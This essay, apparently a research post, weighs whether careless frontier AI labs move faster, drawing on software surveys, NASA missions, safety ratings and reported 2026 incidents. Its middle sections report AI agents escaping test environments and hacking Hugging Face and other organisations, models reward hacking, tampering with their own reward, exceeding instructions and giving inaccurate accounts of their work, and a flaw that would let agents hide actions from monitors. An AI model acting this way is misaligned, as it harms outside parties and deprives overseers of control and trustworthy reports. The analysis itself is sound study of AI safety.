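Frontier labs have more in common with software companies than with factories. DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software teams about how fast they release changes and how often those changes fail. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on nearly 5,000 responses, calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth.

DORA sorted the responses into seven groups. Two groups, with 40% of respondents between them, combined fast releases with stable software. Two others, with 17% between them, were slow and unstable. Fewer respondents fit the pattern that a trade-off between speed and stability would predict. One group, with 15%, was stable but slow, and another, with 11%, released updates regularly but had unstable systems. The remaining 17% had stable software but inefficient processes.

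Across teams, speed and care seem to go together. But DORA's respondents were describing their own work, and someone on a happy, successful team may rate everything about it highly. DORA also found that teams using more AI released changes faster and had more failures. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that under constant pressure to move faster, "stability kind of comes second."

The two findings are compatible. A well-run team can be faster and more stable than a badly run one, and either can still speed up for a while by accepting more failures. Similarly, cutting corners might save any given frontier lab time, even if the labs that cut the most corners are slower on average.

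DORA's measure of stability also covers broken releases, which a team's own engineers soon have to stop and repair. Checks that prevent such failures can easily save the team time, but checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon doesn't save its engineers any repairs.

### NASA's cheap missions

In 1992 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, began a programme to build spacecraft "faster, better, cheaper". The programme is a useful comparison because its engineers deliberately accepted more risk in return for speed, and outsiders could count the results. *Evaluating Small Satellites* (Mosher, Bitten and colleagues, 1999) compared 18 of the new missions with 10 traditional ones.

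| | Traditional | Faster, better, cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Average development time | 7.1 years | 3.6 years |
| Average cost (1998 dollars) | $654 million | $96 million |
| Average launch mass | 3,013 kg | 400 kg |
| Missions lost or cancelled | 1 of 10 | 5 of 18 |
| Missions partly failed | 2 of 10 | 3 of 18 |

The new missions failed more often, but not often enough to cancel the time they saved. If NASA had rebuilt every lost spacecraft from scratch until one worked, a traditional mission would have taken an average of 7.9 years and a new one 5.0 years.

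That comparison leaves out several losses later in 1999. *Faster, Better, Cheaper Revisited* (Ward, 2010) counts 16 missions in the programme. Nine of the first ten succeeded, but four of the five in 1999 failed. Ward, an Air Force officer who wanted the military to adopt the approach, argues that ten successes for less than the price of one large mission to Saturn was a bargain. Even with ten successes in 16 missions, the average time per success would have been under six years.

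But the new spacecraft were also about 87% lighter and carried fewer instruments. Much of the time saving probably came from attempting less, and a lab racing towards a particular capability can't do that. Ward quotes the historian Howard McCurdy, who found that projects went badly when their leaders "reduced cost and schedule faster than they lessened complexity." This fits the idea of a threshold, because engineers could work quickly and safely on simple spacecraft, but failures became common when they hurried complex ones.

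Nobody has convincingly located the threshold. In 2000 David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation scored more than 40 missions for complexity and asked when a mission was too fast and too cheap. Smart, Fryer and Born tried to reproduce his results in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment* (2001), using slightly different data and fewer measures of complexity. Complexity explained 46% of the variation in development time in Bearden's data but 7% in theirs, where only half of the failed missions had been unusually cheap or quick for their complexity.

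Too much caution can also disrupt a project. In *Assessing the Benefits of NASA Category 3, Low Cost Class C/D Missions*, Bitten, Shinn and Mahr describe a small satellite whose team had planned ten major reviews. An outside review team worried about the satellite's cost and made the project team hold more than fifty before finishing the detailed design. Bitten and colleagues found the full cost of the extra reviews hard to quantify but called the disruption significant.

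### Ordinary accidents and rare disasters

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Operators had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and nobody had repaired the broken alarms that could have warned them. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had made real progress on everyday injuries before the explosion. According to the panel's statement, quoted by CBS News, BP wrongly took its falling injury rate as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of major accidents. A safety advisory from the Department of Energy (2007) says BP collected some figures relevant to major accidents but didn't understand or accept what they implied.

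An organisation can therefore be good at preventing everyday injuries and bad at preventing rare disasters. Everyday injuries raise a company's costs within months and happen often enough for managers to see whether their precautions work. But a refinery can neglect its alarms for years before an explosion, saving money and looking well run in the meantime.

AI labs have both kinds of problem. A bug that ruins a training run is like an everyday injury, because the lab soon notices and bears the loss. Weak monitoring of internal AI agents is more like a broken alarm. A capable lab has strong reason to write good training code but much less reason to watch its agents closely, so careless monitoring doesn't necessarily mean careless engineering. Evidence from injuries and software failures therefore probably makes the good-management hypothesis look stronger than it is for the precautions that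 matter most in the selection claim.

The alarms at Texas City, however, suggest that careless organisations may also be less competent. BP neglected the risk of rare disasters partly by maintaining its equipment poorly, and a company that doesn't repair its gauges may have other equipment in bad condition. Labs with poor security might similarly have poor control of their code and data. This link is plausible for security in particular, because the engineers responsible for it often also maintain a lab's training systems.

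### Safety ratings and capability

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to rate AI developers' safety. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

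| Company | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The three companies with the best safety scores also led Epoch AI's capabilities index in October, four months after evidence collection for the safety scores ended. If safety and capability were unrelated, the chance of the same three of nine companies leading on both would be 1 in 84. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide in safety between these three companies and the rest.

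At first sight this strongly favours the good-management hypothesis, but there are several other explanations.

Companies score higher on the index for disclosing what they do. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, which would happen by chance once in 126 times. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish poor safety practices from a lack of disclosure. It doesn't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose the amount.

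A company's age matters too. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, and the three leaders are older. A new company has had less time to build a safety team, write policies or train good models. Money also matters, but it explains less, since Meta and Alibaba are both very rich and neither scores well.

Capability may also make a company more cautious. A company whose model can find thousands of software flaws has more to test and more reason to restrict access than one whose model can't. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, safety and capability are perfectly correlated when teams know only their own capability, even though every team is equally well managed and safety slows all of them.

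Many of the indicators also have little to do with development time. A company can lose marks for its military contracts, its whistleblowing policy or the lack of watermarks on its output without having saved any time. Risk assessment is closer to the work that can delay a model, and xAI received a D- for it, while Z.ai and Alibaba received an F despite having higher overall scores than xAI.

The three leaders matter most for the selection claim, but their ratings provide very little evidence about it. Anthropic has the best safety score and tied for the lead on Epoch's index in October, while Google DeepMind came third on both. This counts slightly against the selection claim, but three companies could easily show this pattern by chance.

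### xAI and DeepSeek

The quick rise of xAI and DeepSeek, neither of which had a strong safety record, is the best evidence that careless labs can be very competent. In January 2025, less than two years after it started, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI had first previewed o1 only four months earlier. xAI also started in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 was competitive with the best public models.

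Approaching the frontier is easier than leading it, though, because a follower knows which methods worked, can read much of the leaders' research and can hire their former staff. DeepSeek and xAI moved faster than the leaders for a time, as many late starters do in other industries. Their progress once they were close to the frontier is a harder test of their competence.

DeepSeek fell behind at first, then made a respectable recovery. In April 2026 it had no model in the top ten on Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare models' answers, and the Future of Life Institute kept it in the index as an exception. DeepSeek released its V4 model soon afterwards, and by October its V4.1-Flash was ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own hacking test. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could explain the slower period just as well as poor management could.

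xAI is better evidence for the good-management hypothesis, because it had one of the world's largest clusters of AI chips and was still behind the leaders with Grok 4.5 in June 2026. Meanwhile its safety rating got worse. It fell from fourth place to seventh between the two editions of the index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's summary says there is no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team, and that no procedure connects its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

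xAI also lost many of its senior people. By February 2026 half of its twelve founders had left. Departures like these can slow a lab far more than a few weeks of testing would. But founders leave for many reasons, including money and disagreements with the owner, and it would be a guess to blame xAI's attitude to safety. The case fits a simpler story in which hurried management caused both the thin safety work and the departures.

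Both companies have had basic security failures. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing users' chats and secret keys. Later that year it emerged that an xAI employee had left a key to private models in public code for about two months. Competent engineers are supposed to prevent such mistakes, so these failures count somewhat in favour of the good-management hypothesis.

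Highly rated labs have had similar failures, which weakens the evidence that low-rated labs are less competent. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that in 2026 their models broke into other companies' systems during tests. These two labs have the highest safety scores in the index, yet their lapses were arguably more serious than those of low-rated labs, partly because their models are more capable. They also disclose more, so a count of known lapses can't establish that low-rated labs are worse at engineering.

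xAI and DeepSeek rule out the strongest version of the good-management hypothesis, in which careless labs are too incompetent to compete. They leave open a weaker version, in which careless labs are a little slower on average. That version could still matter, because the time saved by cutting corners may be small too.

### How strong the link would have to be

We can calculate how strongly carelessness must be linked to incompetence to cancel a given amount of time saved by skipping precautions. Let r be the correlation between how careless labs are and how late they would arrive if all took the same precautions. If r is 0, careless labs are on average as competent as careful ones. If r is 1, the most careless lab would always be the slowest under equal precautions, and how far it lagged would depend on how careless it was.

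Suppose five labs vary in both respects according to bell curves. The least cautious lab will on average be 1.45 standard deviations more careless than the average of its four rivals. Its lack of competence will then delay it, relative to them, by 1.45 × r × the spread of arrival times. This cancels the time it saves by cutting corners when

r = time saved / (1.45 × spread)

With a spread of two months, for example, a saving of 16 days requires a correlation of 16/(1.45 × 61), or 0.18. The table applies the formula to the savings estimated earlier.

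| Time saved by the least cautious lab | Spread of one month | Spread of two months | Spread of four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 days (six-week pretraining delay, AI Futures Project's estimate) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 16 days (dropping safety research, Gan's model) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 4 weeks | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 6 weeks | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 2 months (ignoring a 60-to-90-day wait) | Impossible | 0.69 | 0.34 |

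A wider spread in arrival times makes it easier for incompetence to cancel the saving, because differences in competence then lead to larger differences in arrival time. But luck, which is unrelated to how careless a lab is, also contributes to the spread. If luck accounted for half of the variance in arrival times, r couldn't exceed 0.71 even if carelessness and incompetence were perfectly correlated.

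The existing data cover too few labs to detect correlations this small. With nine labs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with only the three leaders it would have to exceed 0.99. Researchers would need about 240 labs to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18.

Carelessness and incompetence are probably less correlated among labs near the frontier than across the whole industry. Labs that are both careless and badly run tend to fall behind, so the careless labs still near the frontier are mostly those with enough talent or money to make up for their carelessness.

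I estimate a modest positive correlation between care and competence, based on the evidence from software teams and the safety ratings. It is perhaps around 0.3, though anything from zero to 0.5 would be unsurprising.

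## Delays caused by accidents and unreliable models

A lab that is good at engineering can still lose time by taking too few precautions. It may have to repeat part of a training run, withdraw a model it has just released, or reassign staff to find out what went wrong. If AI models do much of its research, it may also build on results that turn out to be false. These delays can happen even if no customer, court or regulator acts.

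A lab that doesn't care about safety can avoid some of these delays, such as a pause to improve security after an accident, but not others, such as a ruined training run. Voluntary pauses accounted for most of the time that developers are known to have lost in 2026.

### A withdrawn update in 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they said. On 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

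OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its release tests didn't measure flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial liked it. OpenAI had to withdraw and redo the update, but it had already released the more capable o3, and GPT-5 followed in August. Withdrawing a model takes little time when the previous version still works, and nothing suggests that this withdrawal delayed training or the next major release.

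### The attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack had begun about a week earlier. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of agents had escaped and hundreds took part in the attack. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the models targeted Hugging Face because it might have material they could use to complete an internal test.

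OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company wouldn't tell Reuters when the slowdown began (*OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, 2026), but Kahn dates the pause to late July.

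The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, 39 days after the company discovered the attack. The accident therefore delayed that run by at most 39 days, and smaller training runs continued for part of that time.

The accident was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Astra had no part in the attack, but *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying its release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", first by the pause and then by extra safety work. OpenAI released it in September as GPT-6 Astra. A careful lab with no accident might still have delayed the model for some of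 those weeks.

OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is the most direct public admission that an accident slowed a leading lab's research, though OpenAI did not say how long the delays were.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that should have had no internet access contacted a public chatbot while doing a search task. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. This time it had teams of agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

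On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that in tests the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done.

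The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra, depending on when in October the cancelled model was due. The delay to research may have been shorter, because OpenAI could apply what it learned from the cancelled model to GPT-6.2.

This delay can count for or against the selection claim. If better training would have prevented the fault, OpenAI lost weeks through earlier carelessness. But a lab that didn't mind the fault would have released the model in October and lost no time, so the delay also came from OpenAI's caution.

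### Pauses at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and on 30 July reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing.

At first, Anthropic seemed less inclined than OpenAI to slow down. In mid-August it said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns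 by trial and error. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

Anthropic had also lost time earlier in the year, before any of these incidents became known. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to win rewards without doing the tasks properly (reward hacking). The company threw away three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that ran and checked them. Staff had been creating environments faster than they could vet them, and during the freeze they flagged more than 10% of those in use.

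| Date in 2026 | What the lab stopped or repeated | Time |
|---|---|---|
| February | Part of Anthropic's training of Mythos Preview | 3 days |
| April | Changes to Anthropic's training environments | About a month |
| From late July | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | 2 weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | At most 39 days |
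| Before 31 August | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training of OpenAI's most advanced models | 11 days |
| October to 17 November | Release of a new Astra model | 2.5 to 7 weeks |

These times overlap, so they can't be added together. Anthropic's November pretraining delay isn't in the table because the company says no incident prompted it.

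### How far the pauses set the labs back

OpenAI's pauses stopped more research than a delay to one pretraining run would, because at first they also kept researchers from using frontier models for many tasks. The progress lost, as a share of the time paused, may therefore be larger than the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic's November delay, but nobody has published a figure for OpenAI.

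OpenAI stayed near the front despite two pauses and a cancelled release, roughly tying with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index in mid-November. This doesn't prove that the accidents caused little delay, since OpenAI might otherwise have been ahead. Anthropic had also paused some training, which would have narrowed any gap that OpenAI's delays opened.

The repairs can delay a developer longer than the pause does. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training to safety, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). If those are percentages of all its compute, and half of that compute had been going to capability research, Gan's formula gives a delay of 18 to 39 days over an 18-month race.

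OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its internal work. Before July, it had concentrated on the uses it considered most dangerous and left some tests and training runs unmonitored. It estimates that the new monitors use about 20% as much compute as it takes to run the models they monitor. Suppose half of a lab's research compute needs this monitoring (an invented share). Monitoring would then delay the lab by about 16 days over the same 18 months, according to Gan's formula, so a lab that left out the monitors would save roughly as much time as OpenAI lost in its first pause. One accident that caused a similar pause would cancel the saving if all progress stopped, but not if much of the research continued.

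### When AI models do the research

An unreliable model mainly annoys its users when it works as a chatbot, but if a lab uses it for AI research, the lab may train the next model with a method that doesn't work, which would delay that model's development.

Small error rates matter when a lab combines many results. To use invented numbers, suppose a large training run depends on ten improvements found by AI agents. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are sound is about 90%. With a 5% chance of error in each, it falls to about 60%.

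A lab can check every result, but checking takes time too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project that once took people 20 days takes agents 2 days, plus 4 days for staff to check the work. The lab is then only 3.3 times as fast as before, not ten times. If the agents reported their work honestly enough to halve the checking, it would be five times as fast. Training models to be honest is safety work that could save more time than it takes, and the benefit grows as AI does more of the research.

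Some models had faults in 2026 that would make them poor researchers. IANS reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September, could give inaccurate accounts of its own work. Early testers of the GPT-6.2 models complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*), though OpenAI believes some of them missed last-minute improvements. Neither report is specifically about AI research, but a lab that believed a model's false account of an experiment might waste computing power on a poor method, whether or not the lab was otherwise careful.

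A model might also work less well on some kinds of research than on others. As an invented example, it might complete 40 of 100 coding tasks from capability research but only 30 of 100 from safety research.

This fault wouldn't slow a careless lab, which would mostly skip the safety work it affects. It could even help that lab, since a careful rival using a similar model would need about a third more effort to complete the same number of safety tasks. But if the model did worse on capability research instead, a lab with weak monitoring might lose months to poor work without knowing why.

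The best evidence that neglecting safety work can make a model unreliable comes from an Anthropic experiment. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that other models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model attacked systems outside its test environment and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. A model that tampers with its own scores would be unreliable for judging whether a new training method works.

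Anthropic selected only flawed environments for the experiment, so ordinary carelessness probably has a smaller effect. Vetting environments also removes broken tasks that waste training, so even a lab that cares only about capability has a good reason to do it. Such a lab would lose its speed advantage only if it was too disorganised to vet its environments.

A model that breaks rules can also be productive. OpenAI has described a model that kept trying when it hit a restriction, where earlier models would have stopped, and that sometimes looked for ways to act outside its test environment. In OpenAI's example, the model was being tested on training a small language model quickly, and it also developed a method that brought a significant improvement. A lab that cared only about speed might accept such behaviour in exchange for the discoveries.

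### Labs that carry on after an accident

The accidents of 2026 are weak evidence that careless labs have more accidents. The two labs with the best safety ratings had accidents, and Meta, which was rated fourth, disclosed one too. A less careful lab may have had similar accidents without noticing.

Anthropic and OpenAI still appeared to have cut corners. Anthropic said its tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, and Chen blamed flawed testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. OpenAI's September accident came a month after it announced its first improvements, which suggests that an incomplete fix can lead to a second stoppage.

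But neither lab had to stop for as long as it did. The attack on Hugging Face damaged another company's systems, not OpenAI's training run, and Anthropic could have avoided its investigation by not looking for problems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. As long as each lab decides for itself how long to pause, the least cautious one can fix the immediate fault and continue training.

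Even if a careless lab did stop, accidents would have to be fairly likely or cause very long delays to cancel its advantage. Suppose it saves 16 days by dropping safety research and competes against four otherwise equal labs, with a spread of two months. The table gives the extra risk of one accident, compared with its rivals, that would bring its chance of coming first back down to 20%.

| Delay caused by the accident | Additional risk that cancels the 16-day saving |
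|---|---|
| 14 days (OpenAI's first pause) | None is high enough |
| 25 days (both of OpenAI's pauses) | About 67% |
| 39 days (the longest possible hold on OpenAI's largest run) | About 47% |
| 90 days (invented) | About 28% |

The middle rows count every day of a pause as a full day's delay, which favors the view that accidents slow down careless developers. If research continued at half speed during the 39 days, the additional risk would have to be more than 80%.

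A lab would find it harder to ignore an accident that corrupted its own research. Reuters reports that a pilot review by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research earlier in 2026 found flaws in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards. If agents used such a flaw to secretly alter training data or experimental results, even a lab indifferent to safety would have to work out which results it could trust and repeat the rest. None of the accidents that OpenAI and Anthropic described that summer did this kind of damage.

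## Commercial and recruiting returns to safety and reliability

A careful lab could recover the time it spends on safety by avoiding accidents. It could also attract better researchers, or more customers, whose money buys chips. If these gains are large enough, the careful lab is no slower than a careless rival, and the selection claim fails even if every precaution takes time.

The gains from a precaution depend partly on whether people outside the lab notice it and benefit from it. A programmer soon finds out if a model's code calls a function that doesn't exist, or if its output describes tests it never ran. Work that makes a model more reliable or helpful therefore tends to make it easier to sell, as OpenAI's InstructGPT suggested in 2022.

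The same programmer can't see how well the lab guards its model's weights or how closely it watches its own agents. A catastrophe would also hurt people regardless of whose model they had paid for, so choosing the careful lab gives a customer almost no extra protection. Some precautions, such as a filter that refuses a security researcher's legitimate request, make the product worse for particular customers. Customers might still reward such precautions if they take them as a sign that the company is well run.

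### How much extra revenue would make up for a delay

Gan's formula gives the extra revenue a careful lab would need to finish on the same day as a rival that skips its precautions. The table assumes an 18-month race, compute proportional to the lab's budget, and extra revenue from the first day.

| Time lost to safety work | Extra revenue needed if customers pay for all compute | Extra revenue needed if customers pay for half |
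|---|---|---|
| 2–3 days (the AI Futures Project's estimate for Anthropic's pretraining delay) | 1.5% | 3% |
| 16 days (safety research in Gan's model) | 10% | 20% |
| 6 weeks | 29% | 57% |
| 2 months | 45% | 89% |

The extra revenue in the first two rows is not very hard for a fast-growing company to reach, but it has to come from customers who would have gone elsewhere if the lab had been less careful.

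Turning money into computing power also takes time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, yet it was paying much more for compute at short notice than under its long contracts. However, suppliers sign long contracts based on expected sales, so a lab with loyal customers can secure chips before those customers have paid for them.

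Some of the money also ends up with competitors. Anthropic rents computing power from Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX can spend that money on chips for xAI, although it can't use the chips it has rented out.

### Anthropic's sales

Anthropic is the best test of whether caution helps a lab commercially, because it has the highest safety rating of the leading labs and sells mainly to businesses. Its revenue has grown very quickly. The figures up to June come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), and the last one comes from Nolan.

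| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, more than half of it from businesses (Rike and Buchanan 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*). Anthropic was therefore earning about 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, even though OpenAI had reached a mass audience first and their best models scored roughly the same on Epoch AI's index that autumn.

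Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year and half of the Fortune 500 pay it $100,000. But its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few purchasing decisions account for much of its success.

Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

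### Why businesses chose it

Capability alone explains much of this record. Menlo Ventures concludes that "money follows capability" and describes the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as a turning point, because the model could carry out long tasks with little supervision. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, traffic from AI agents tripled in the following week. Spending on the labs' own coding agents then grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year.

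Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many large companies already buy their software. A lab that cut safety corners could also have focused on business customers and sold through those marketplaces.

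Customers seem to like Anthropic's product. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July although its models cost more to use. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports that current and former users gave Claude a net satisfaction score of 56.2 and Gemini 46.5, with Grok near the bottom. This fits the idea that reliability sells. Alignment training may well contribute to Claude's popularity, since an agent that reports its own work honestly is more useful for coding. But users may simply be satisfied because the model is more capable, and their satisfaction is almost no evidence about precautions against catastrophe.

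The summer and autumn of 2026 are more informative, because the models' relative quality changed quickly. In May, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in data from Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for US businesses. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that these businesses switched easily between labs because of performance, price and rules on data. Chang's *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (2026) reports that by late August OpenAI was gaining in business spending and Fable 5 was selling less well than expected.

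In the week of 7 September, spending on OpenAI's models through OpenRouter passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) also describes a Ramp chart on which GPT-6 Astra overtook Fable that month. Anthropic still led Ramp's broader index in August, with 43.8% of businesses paying it and 39.8% paying OpenAI. The OpenRouter and Ramp data both leave out many large companies, which buy through negotiated contracts.

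Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slower third quarter partly on how impressive Astra was and on several Claude models that people disliked. He also mentions problems with how Fable retains customers' data. Labs can keep data to detect misuse, and if that was Anthropic's reason, its caution caused some of the lost sales.

Business customers moved towards the better model in September, even though Anthropic hadn't suddenly become less careful than OpenAI. This suggests that a reputation for safety keeps few customers for long. They may be even harder to keep as the market slows. Total AI spending in Ramp's data rose by only 1.65% in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*), so a lab now has to take more of its new business from rivals.

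### OpenAI's gains after its accident

OpenAI has a lower safety rating than Anthropic and has reportedly rushed several tests, so its sales are a useful comparison. OpenAI's share of spending in Menlo's data rose over the year. It gained on Anthropic in August and September, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If customers punished carelessness heavily, OpenAI should have done badly in those months.

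However, OpenAI's customers had few obviously safer alternatives. Anthropic had disclosed its own break-ins on 30 July, and a business that wanted a model of that quality could hardly avoid both companies. Their behavior is therefore good evidence that the attack didn't ruin OpenAI's sales, but weaker evidence that customers don't care about such attacks.

An August survey of AI buyers points in the same direction. Marshall reports that 33% of the companies that named a main platform for their agents chose OpenAI's and 11% chose Anthropic's. Among all respondents, 28% said their main concern about letting a model provider control their agents was inflexibility, and 16% said it was being locked in to one supplier. These are mostly worries about convenience and cost. The survey had only 169 qualified respondents, who chose to take part, and the leading platform changed from month to month.

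Developers with much worse safety ratings have also gained users but have earned little from them. Open models, including those from DeepSeek and Z.ai, rose from 11% to 19% of usage in Menlo's data but received only 4% of spending. Low prices explain that small share of spending at least as well as the developers' attitude to safety does.

### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

Caution can also help a lab recruit people who care about it. This is central to what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company sets an example, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes others to follow.

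Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding and that many joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

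If this works as he describes, a small hiring advantage could make up for the time spent on a good deal of safety work. A lab whose researchers progressed 3% faster over an 18-month race would gain 16 days, as much as dropping safety research saves in Gan's model.

But the account comes from a chief executive with an obvious interest in it, and he doesn't say how many people joined for this reason. He also hears mainly from candidates who accepted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the practice appealing but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a safety practice whether or not it was their deciding reason. Rivals would then get a false impression of what recruits want.

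Pay is an equally plausible reason to join. Rijo reports that Anthropic's stock-based compensation came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, for about 5,300 employees. That averages roughly $415,000 each in six months. Anthropic also matches employees' donations to charity, which gives people who want to do good a financial reason to join.

A net flow of researchers from other labs to Anthropic would be some evidence for Amodei's account, but it wouldn't settle it, because people also move to companies that pay more, have better models or are about to sell shares. A better test would look at which lab researchers choose when they have similar offers from two, or track a lab's hiring after it drops a precaution and keeps pay the same.

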